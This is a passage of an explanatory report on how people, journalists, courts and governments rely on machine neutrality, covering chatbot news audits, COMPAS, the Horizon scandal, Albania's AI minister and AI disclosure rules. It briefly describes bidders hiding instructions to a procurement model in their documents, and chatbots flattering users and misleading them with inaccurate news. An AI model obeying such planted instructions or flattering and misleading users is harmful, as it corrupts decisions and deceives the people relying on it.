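In these experiments, an AI label did little to make news look less biased, and it often lowered trust in the source. People's existing beliefs about machines predicted their ratings better than the label did. But none of the experiments was designed to change those beliefs, so they can't show that believing in machines *causes* someone to see less bias. Wischnewski and Krämer asked people about machines after they had read the article, so those who liked an algorithm's article may have thought better of machines as a result.

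### Asking a chatbot for the news

Chatbot users have chosen to ask an AI, so they may differ from people who see an AI byline in an experiment. In 2026, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Many more people see AI answers at the top of their search results. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54% had seen one in the past week. Half of those who see these answers trust them, and a third say they always or often click the links.

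Readers can't always check an AI assistant's answer by clicking its links. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. The problems they counted as significant included inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader.

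| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

News reports usually quote the 45% figure, but Gemini's sourcing problems account for much of it. The other three assistants average about 34%. Across all four, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems and 14% lacked important context.

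One of Gemini's answers combined several faults. When Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as serious reporting, altered the quotation, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this. A user who clicked the link would have found that it didn't support the answer, but would have had to find the original programme to learn that it was a joke.

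Assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so users were rarely warned off by a refusal. They did best on simple facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, where 9% of answers had significant problems other than sourcing. For "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", 40% of answers had such problems. That question requires an assistant to separate fact from opinion and attribute the opinions, and it is the kind of question for which a user would most want a neutral source.

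The broadcasters compete with AI companies for audiences. Their journalists didn't rate any human-written answers for comparison, so the test doesn't show how a newspaper's own summaries would have scored. The test also used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% since its first test, published in February 2025.

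Newer systems still make such mistakes. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles about those images and claims. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. Checking each fact in such an answer would not reveal the problem.

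Users seem to know that AI news is imperfect but to prefer it to clicking on individual stories anyway. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) quotes the researcher Nick Hagar: "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect." Other people are more trusting. In BBC research that EBU cites, just over a third of British adults, including almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. But 74% of Britons told Ipsos that they don't trust AI enough to use its output unchecked. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the surveys reached different kinds of people or the wording changed their answers.

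### How often journalists check AI output

Reporters use the same kinds of tools, and their mistakes reach more people. The best survey of them is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which covers a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists in late 2024. Of these, 56% used AI at work at least once a week, mostly for routine language tasks. At least once a month, 49% used it for transcription or captions and 33% for translation, compared with 22% for researching stories, 12% for verifying facts or sources and 10% for first drafts.

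More recent figures suggest wider use. Press Gazette's *How journalists are using AI* (2026) reports that only 21% of journalists surveyed said they don't use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, and that 43% used them for research and fact-checking. This category is broader than those in the British survey, so comparing the two surveys can't establish how fast such use has grown.

Neither set of figures shows how often journalists verify what AI tells them. The British questionnaire covered 31 tasks, attitudes, training and newsroom rules, but its published list of topics doesn't include checking. In the most closely related question, 44% said their main outlet has guidelines on human oversight of AI, but staff may not follow such guidelines when a deadline is close. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares how the BBC, Reuters and the Guardian manage accuracy,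 but it relies on public documents, trial evaluations and industry reports, which are also weak evidence of what individual reporters do each day.

Published articles offer indirect evidence of how journalists treat AI as a source. Researchers found that news articles written with disclosed or detected help from language models are produced faster but cite fewer sources, especially primary ones. Their analysis and a randomised experiment suggest two causes: the model draws on a narrower set of sources, and journalists search for and evaluate information less actively. The second is close to automation bias. But an article that cites fewer sources can still be correct, and the researchers counted only sources visible to readers, so they would have missed calls a reporter made to confirm a detail.

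If one AI answer in five has a serious accuracy problem, as in the EBU test, and the errors are independent, a reporter who uses five answers unchecked has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one flawed answer. The risk in a real newsroom could be much lower, because many journalists use AI mainly to transcribe interviews and may have better tools than the free assistants of 2025. It could also be higher, because the EBU chose its questions well in advance and so included less breaking news, which is difficult for assistants.

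In the British survey, 57% of journalists were extremely concerned about AI's effect on accuracy, but concern was considerably lower among those who used AI every day. Regular use may have reassured them, or journalists who worry less may use AI more. If regular use did reassure them, the journalists with the most AI output to check may also feel the least need to check it, but the survey can't show this.

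### Testing a program from outside

Journalists also check machines on the public's behalf. The best-known example is *Machine Bias*, published by the American news organisation ProPublica in 2016. It examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company that sold COMPAS, Northpointe, did not disclose how it calculated the scores, so the reporters tested the results:

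1. *Scores.* They used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.
2. *Outcomes.* They searched criminal records to see who faced new charges within two years.
3. *Errors.* They compared how often the scores had been wrong about black and white defendants.

The table treats medium and high scores together as "higher risk", as ProPublica did.

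| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Faced new charges within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new charges | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those with new charges | 28% | 48% |
| Faced new charges, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who faced no new charges were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk. White defendants who did face new charges were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated lower-risk. The questionnaire did not ask about race, so the program could give defendants with identical answers the same rating and still produce this difference.

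Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure of fairness. The company argued that a given score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because a judge sees the score before anyone knows what the defendant will do. The last row shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, which supports Northpointe.

Other researchers soon showed that an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both standards if one group reoffends more often. Suppose a program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 reoffend, it correctly flags 30 and wrongly flags 20, which is 40% of those who don't reoffend. In a group of 100 of whom 30 reoffend, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 12, which is 17% of those who don't. A flag is equally reliable in both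 groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

ProPublica and Northpointe therefore disagreed less about the numbers than about which differences the task justifies. A difference counts as group bias if the task doesn't justify it, and the records couldn't settle whether it did. The records also track new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the first row exaggerates the difference in behaviour, and the last row makes the ratings look more reliable for black defendants than they are.

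The method depends on access to outcomes. Criminal records are often public in the United States, but employers' records of staff performance are not, so a reporter would struggle to test a hiring program in the same way. Chatbots are easier to question, because anybody can type in 30 questions. But there is no comparable record for checking whether an answer about Viktor Orbán is fair, so the EBU needed 271 journalists to rate the answers.

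### Whether reporters question claims of objectivity

Investigations like ProPublica's take months and are a small part of what the media publish about AI. Content analyses could count how often ordinary coverage repeats companies' claims that their products are objective and how often it challenges them. The largest recent analysis covers related themes but does not count either. For *AI, Media, and People*, Sunghwan Kim and Jaemin Jung analysed 56,000 Korean news stories and 68,000 reader comments on generative AI from early 2023 to mid-2024. Reporters, echoing experts, presented AI as a high-stakes industrial gamble and warned about misinformation, ethics and disruption to whole industries.

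This coverage included criticism, but a story can warn about misinformation and still describe a hiring program as unbiased. The editors' summary of the analysis doesn't mention claims of objectivity. No published count seems to show how often reporters repeat such claims, or whether reporters have become more sceptical since 2016.

Evidence on what journalists believe is just as limited. A review by Sangyon Oh and Jaemin Jung in the same issue found that many worry about algorithms planting bias in their coverage, which suggests that they don't assume AI is neutral. Waddell cites a 2017 experiment in which journalists, like the general public, rated automated news as higher in quality than human-written news. But a higher quality rating doesn't show that they considered it more impartial, and those systems mostly turned data into short reports.

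The British survey asked journalists about seven possible harms from AI, but no published result shows how many think AI is less biased than a human colleague or source. Only 27% of journalists said their main outlet had guidelines on bias and fairness in AI, the lowest share for any issue in the survey. The Reuters Institute suggests this may be because some biases come from how AI models are trained, and news organisations can do little about them.

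## How officials, courts and lawmakers rely on machine neutrality

A reporter who trusts an AI answer too readily can mislead her readers. An official who does so can cause someone to lose a job, and a court can imprison an innocent person. Governments can also write an assumption about machines into law, and then everyone has to act on it, including people who don't believe it.

### Whether officials defer to algorithms

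Public bodies often adopt algorithms in the hope of overcoming officials' prejudices. Officials could defeat that purpose by accepting an algorithm's advice even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), or by accepting it mainly when it matches a stereotype they already hold (selective adherence).

In 2023, researchers published three Dutch experiments that tested for these biases. Participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some thought an algorithm had made the prediction, and others thought a human expert had. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background.

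| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This can lead to unequal treatment even when the algorithm treats both groups alike. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for ten minority teachers and ten majority teachers. If officials accept six of the predictions about minority teachers and four of those about majority teachers, the minority suffers 50% more unfair decisions.

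But participants were about as selective with the human expert's advice as with the algorithm's. If they had followed the algorithm because they thought it was neutral, they should have given its predictions more weight than the expert's, but they didn't in any of the three experiments.

The civil servants showed no selective adherence. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal had made them wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants who hadn't heard of the scandal, and professional training could also explain the result.

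These findings seem to conflict with the University of Washington hiring experiment, in which people reproduced an AI's racial bias whichever group it favoured. But the job candidates in that experiment were about equally qualified, so the AI's recommendation could break a tie. The Dutch participants had a reason to resist the prediction because they had evidence that it was wrong.

No direct replication with civil servants seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Members of the public followed incorrect AI advice 9% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets (only 20 cases). Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment covers only one form of automation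 bias and can't show how often people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Interviews with officials who deal directly with the public give a similar impression. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that these officials most often combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgment. Some ignored the advice, and few simply deferred to it. But these are the officials' own accounts, and people are usually reluctant to admit to rubber-stamping a computer's decisions, so deference may be more common than the interviews suggest.

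Individual officials therefore seem to defer to machines less than critics of automation fear, at least when they can see a reason for doubt. But an institution can still defer for them, by making a rule that presumes the machine is right until somebody proves otherwise.

### The presumption that a computer was working

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

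The law used to be stricter. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, described the old test in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of proceedings in the House of Lords. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show three things:

1. Nobody had used the computer improperly.
2. It had been operating properly at all the relevant times.
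3. Any faults had not affected its output.

The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, disliked this test because a case could fail on what it regarded as a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the test. The repeal took effect in 2000, and the Law Gazette describes it as the Post Office getting its way.

At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, courts relied on its figures to convict more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting.

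Suppose Horizon showed a shortfall of £20,000 at a branch. Section 69 would have required the Post Office to produce evidence that the system was working, whereas the presumption required the subpostmaster to produce evidence that it wasn't. She could deny taking the money, but that wouldn't distinguish her from a thief, and the records that might have revealed a fault belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

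The presumption concerns accuracy, not neutrality, and an unbiased machine can still make errors. But a belief that machines have no motives could have made Horizon's figures more persuasive. A subpostmaster accused of theft has an obvious reason to lie, so someone weighing their word against the figures might easily have treated the software's lack of a motive as evidence that the figures were true.

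It is hard to know how many convictions the old test would have prevented. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist's blog post, nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case involving a subpostmaster. The presumption could still have mattered, because lawyers rarely need to quote an assumption that everyone in court shares. It also determined what the Post Office could leave out of its case.

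The old test also had weaknesses. A reader who had worked as an expert witness since the early 1990s commented on the blog that section 69 had too many exceptions, and that courts argued about who was qualified to vouch for a computer. In one famous case, a store detective from Marks & Spencer vouched for the computer.

The history of Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software, also suggests that section 69 was a poor safeguard. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for Capture's users, told the Lords in March 2026 that the program was faulty and ran from floppy disks that could become corrupted. Parallel Parliament records his estimate that fewer than 30 cases were under review. The first was then heading to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. Because Capture came before Horizon, section 69 was probably still in force when most of these people went to court,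 but it didn't protect them.

The Post Office's conduct explains much of the Horizon scandal. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. An organisation willing to hide known faults might also have found someone to certify that Horizon was working. Even so, section 69 would have given defence lawyers a chance to question that person under oath and made it harder for the Post Office to stay silent about the faults.

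### Attempts to change the presumption

Several justice ministers have acknowledged the problem since 2018, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025. Governments have been reluctant to go further. In April 2024, the government objected that "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, responded by asking, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, how something so pervasive could be allowed to remain above the law.

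In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a milder version, under which courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the government's objection, because a prosecutor could still rely on an undisputed phone record without calling an engineer, and would need proof of reliability only when the defence had a reasonable challenge.

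Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for over a decade, supported her with foreign examples that the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict authentication process. He told the Lords that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

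The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, according to Parallel Parliament. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that her approach left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill has since become law, according to UK Parliament.

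On May 1, 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The draft is meant to make lawyers comply with existing statutes on hearsay and computer output. It may lead to more questions about where a figure came from, but it would not end the presumption.

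American courts are debating a rule of evidence designed for AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of work on whether the federal rules can ensure that AI-generated evidence is reliable and authentic. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without a human expert to meet reliability standards similar to those for expert testimony. The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it thinks the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. In May 2026 the committee decided to gather more views, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference in the autumn.

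Rule 707 would help a defendant like those in the Horizon cases only if it covered ordinary accounting software. It would also have to give her enough information to contest the figures, because a reliability test is of limited use to someone who can't see how the system failed.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual "minister" with the face and voice of an actor, who would take charge of public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He also promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption", in remarks quoted by AP (2025).

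Diella had already been working since January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, and had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents, according to Particle News' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. Helping a citizen obtain a certificate is very different from choosing between rival construction firms, so success at the first is little evidence of ability at the second.

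Diella's title of minister is symbolic. TechBriefly's *Albania appoints Diella AI minister for public procurement* (2025) explains that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged 18 or over. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The portal belongs to AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, and Microsoft helped with the project. The people who control Diella therefore answer to the government whose contracts it is supposed to keep free of corruption.

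Rama planned to move decisions on tenders from the ministries to Diella step by step. The stated aim was to eliminate human involvement in bidding, according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). This would remove officials who might notice a bribe along with those who might take one. When Rama announced the plan, the government had not defined who would oversee the system or what legal authority its decisions would have. Gazmend Bardhi, an opposition politician, called the plan potentially unconstitutional.

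Rama makes the no-motives claim, and he is right that software doesn't want money. But corrupt officials can rig a tender before anyone compares the bids. Suppose a ministry needs a road repaired, and an official requires bidders to have ten years' experience with a type of asphalt machine that only his cousin's firm owns. Diella could apply that rule identically to every bidder, and the cousin would still win. The fault would lie in the choice of rule, as it did with the screening program that scored unbroken employment.

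Diella's developer, the agency AKSHI, soon faced corruption allegations. Authorities arrested its director general and her deputy in December 2025, according to ODINT, an unsigned investigative website that also describes 12 manipulated tenders. ODINT is a weak source for the details, and an arrest isn't a conviction. The allegations concern the agency's tenders and don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why it matters who maintains a system presented as incorruptible.

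The actor, Anila Bisha, has gone to court as well. She told AFP in February 2026 that the government had exploited her image (*Actor behind Albania’s AI ‘Minister’ wants her face back*, 2026). She is seeking €1 million in moral damages from Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company that worked on the avatar. DW writes that people have been calling her "Minister Diella" in public for months.

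Full automation of tenders still seems some way off. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* describes a plan to have an AI procurement system before 2030. Rama says everything from market research to contract monitoring will take place on screen and leave a trace. This is a better argument than the one about Diella's character, because a losing bidder or an auditor could use the records to find out what went wrong, provided outsiders can see them.

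Albania may have had stronger reasons for the project than a belief in neutral machines. It wants to join the European Union and has to show progress against corruption. An AI minister also attracts far more attention than a new procurement law. Rama could have wanted to show progress and attract attention without thinking that Diella would be impartial, and his public statements aren't enough to establish what he privately believes.

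### Whether automation reduces bribery and favouritism

The general case for automating such decisions is stronger than the Albanian example. An official can sell a favour only if he has the power to grant it. If a published formula decides who gets a licence or a contract, he has less to sell, and applicants have less reason to pay him. A formula also gives a minister's nephew no advantage. Porter observed that personal discretion works badly for people whom others see as different. The same applies to applicants without connections, who have the most to gain from a system in which connections don't count.

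Much of this can be done without AI. When parts of India and Indonesia moved bidding for public works online, economists found that winning firms more often came from outside the region. Roads in India were better, and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays. One would expect this if local officials had been steering contracts to local firms and online bidding made that harder. But governments did not pay lower prices, and the economists measured the results of the projects rather than bribery itself.

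Those reforms changed who could see and enter a tender, but people still ran it. They are evidence that openness helps, but they don't show that a machine should choose the winner. No study seems to have measured whether bribery falls when an AI system awards contracts. "100% free of corruption" would be very hard to verify, because people who pay bribes try to hide them. Researchers could instead count how many tenders attract only one bidder, or compare prices for similar work before and after an AI system starts awarding contracts.

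A language model would also bring new risks. A bidder could hide instructions to the model in his documents, or use another AI to find phrases that score highly. Neither trick depends on the model having motives of its own. Automation would concentrate power as well. Someone corrupting procurement in twenty ministries must currently find a willing official in each, but with one central system he may need only the person who can change its settings.

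*AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper on Albania, argues that governments have to provide a legal and policy framework for responsible use of AI. Even the optimistic view, that AI helps by taking discretion away from officials, implies a need for oversight, because somebody has to check that the discretion hasn't passed to the people who run the software.

### The American order on neutral AI

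Authorities in Britain and Albania assumed or promised that a machine could be trusted, but the US government began with suspicion. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets conditions for the large language models federal agencies buy.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order bars models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Trump's stated concern was that DEI principles lead to "the suppression or distortion of factual information" (quoted in MeriTalk).

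The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles:

1. *Truth-seeking.* Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
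2. *Ideological neutrality.* Models must be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The second principle is mostly about developers' values, and the word "intentionally" narrows it. A developer that secretly instructed a model to praise one party would clearly violate it. If the model unintentionally leaned towards that party because of its training data, the developer could argue that it had complied, though an agency could reply that the model still wasn't a nonpartisan tool.

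The principles can also conflict. When the evidence on a disputed question strongly favours one side, a truthful answer will look partisan to the other side. OMB does not explain how to resolve such cases, and it sets no minimum score for models on tests of bias.

Agencies must now ask vendors for more information than before. At a minimum, they must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with the regulations of a US state or foreign country.

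It can also ask for the results and methods of bias tests. OMB gives the example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare how readily the model complies and how well it argues each side. Ordinary users rarely make this comparison.

Agencies are to treat compliance with these requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, and can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. In May, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the guidance on to its contracting officers. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends them.

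The added oversight is modest in some respects. Leading developers already publish much of what agencies must request, and the bias tests are optional. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. The order covers only what the government buys, so private employers don't have to follow it.

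Still, the ideal of a neutral machine led to more checking here, whereas a simple theory of complacency predicts less. People who think machines should be neutral, but suspect they aren't, have a reason to demand tests.

The suspicion had a political source. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has described the order as aimed mainly at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), although it found that the guidance reads more like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that the suspicion was also widely shared among both Republicans and Democrats. But by singling out DEI, the government decided in advance which values count as ideological. A vendor could satisfy the government by removing one slant and leaving or adding another, and officials who share the second slant would have trouble noticing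 it.

The same administration has been less demanding about group bias than about political slant. A company that sells the government a chatbot may now have to explain how it tested the model for slant, but the administration has moved to drop the four-fifths guidelines on hiring. If it drops them, a company that sells employers a screening program will have one less federal standard to meet when the program passes applicants from one group at half the rate of another.

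## What disclosure and oversight rules achieve

Under the American order, a vendor has to give a federal agency a summary of how it trained and tested its model. Rules written for the general public usually ask for much less, often only a notice that people are dealing with AI. The European Union's AI Act requires such notices and, for systems it classes as high-risk, human oversight as well. The duties take effect at different times:

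| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI, and labelling deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026 |
| Adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in listed areas, including hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

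EU lawmakers postponed the oversight duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready. By October the standards bodies had published only one of them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

The notice duty covers only systems that communicate with people directly, so it doesn't apply to a screening program that scores applications in the background. The high-risk rules include a separate duty to tell applicants about such a program, but it doesn't take effect until December 2027.

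### What a label does to trust

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers can leave out the notice only if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are talking to AI. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters such as politics or public health must label it, unless a qualified person or an editor has reviewed its substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

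The Commission expects the notice to help people "calibrate their trust". But a user can do that only if she knows how well the system performs, and the notice doesn't include this. She has to rely on what she already thinks of machines, so the same label may raise trust in someone who accepts the machine heuristic and lower it in someone who thinks machines are rigid. In the byline experiments, an AI label rarely made news seem less biased and often lowered trust.

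The fall in trust is best documented for people who admit to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the fall. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory also made no difference, according to the journal that published the research (OBHDP, 2025, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*).

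In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosure reduces trust, using a case much like the screening program. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources said she had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. They objected that it wasn't common practice, that she was "taking the easy route", and that relying on AI for something so human could seem insincere. The questions suggested some of these answers, for instance by asking whether she was doing her job properly, so the interviews can't show what people would have raised unprompted. In a follow-up experiment, though, disclosing AI use also made people seem less committed and less authentic, which accounted for much of the loss of trust.

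These are complaints about the person using the AI. Someone could make all of them and still believe that ChatGPT treats every applicant alike. A label can therefore lower trust in a recruiter without weakening belief in the program's neutrality.

A Chinese experiment from spring 2024 found that a label can also raise trust in false claims. The researchers showed 433 people four accurate and four false short posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social media site Weibo. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it was AI-generated. The notice made the accurate posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale and the false ones more credible, apparently by about 0.7 points. The false posts should have lost credibility if the notice had made people read more carefully.

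The researchers suggest that the notice helped false claims that sounded factual by making people think of machines as objective. Accurate posts may have suffered because readers felt the lack of a human expert's judgment. But the researchers didn't measure whether the notice changed readers' thinking this way. Among people with a low opinion of AI, the notice gave false claims about food a smaller boost, which fits the explanation, but there was no such difference for claims about disease. Most other studies of labels on scientific and health information have found that they simply lower ratings, so this result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

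A label seems most likely to lower trust when people expect personal effort from whoever did the work. It may raise trust when people think well of machines and are judging a factual claim they can't easily check, though the evidence for this is much weaker. The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, finds that only some disclosures reduce trust, and describes a trade-off between readers' trust and their desire for more transparency.

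### Labels that don't change what people believe

People's trust in an AI can change without changing how much it influences them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that messages were no less persuasive when people knew that an AI had written them.

In the flattery experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human", which is close to what Article 50 requires. It had no detectable effect, which is unsurprising if participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The notice is more useful to people who would otherwise think they were writing to a person, but it can't help them tell a fair answer from a slanted one.

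The two banners that warned about flattery made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again (*d* = 0.15 and 0.11). The banners didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings. The researchers also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters its users but doubt that it is flattering *them*. If so, warnings might protect people mainly by reducing how often they return, and would do little during a conversation. Wording may matter, since the more forceful warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, though that warning was about bias rather than flattery.

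### Showing people the training data

A company could disclose what its AI learned from, but this would help reveal bias only if people noticed an imbalance in the data and realised how it would affect the results. For example, a system trained mostly on one group's faces will often do worse on another's.

Chen, Jang and Sundar tested whether they do in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype AI that classified facial expressions, and 769 people took part in three experiments:

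1. *Race linked to emotion.* The happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black.
2. *A missing group.* Participants might see, for example, only white faces in both the happy and the sad categories.
3. *Comparisons.* Equal numbers of Black and white participants saw one of five sets of faces, including reversed versions of the earlier sets and one in which race and emotion were unrelated.

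Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias when asked whether an AI that reads facial expressions treated every racial group equally. They generally became suspicious only when they saw it misread Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. Black participants were more likely to notice the racial imbalance in the training data, mainly when the unhappy faces were Black.

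Sundar was surprised that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face". But the question was about how the AI treated people, so some participants may have noticed that all the happy faces were white without realising that the AI would learn to associate the two. A disclosure that only displays the pattern more clearly would help people who overlook it, but not those who need its consequences explained.

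Sundar also said that people often trust AI to be neutral when it isn't. That trust may be part of the reason, but someone with no opinion about machines could also look at a page of faces without thinking to count them by race.

Disclosing training data can even create unwarranted trust in a system. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which 597 people saw information about the training data or the people who had labelled it. Signs of racial diversity in either led participants to expect fairer results and trust the AI more. But diverse data doesn't guarantee fair results. The biased version of the screening program could be trained on equal numbers of people from groups A and B and still reject more of group B for gaps in their employment. If an employer truthfully advertised the balanced data, applicants might trust the program more despite its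 bias.

### Publishing error rates by group

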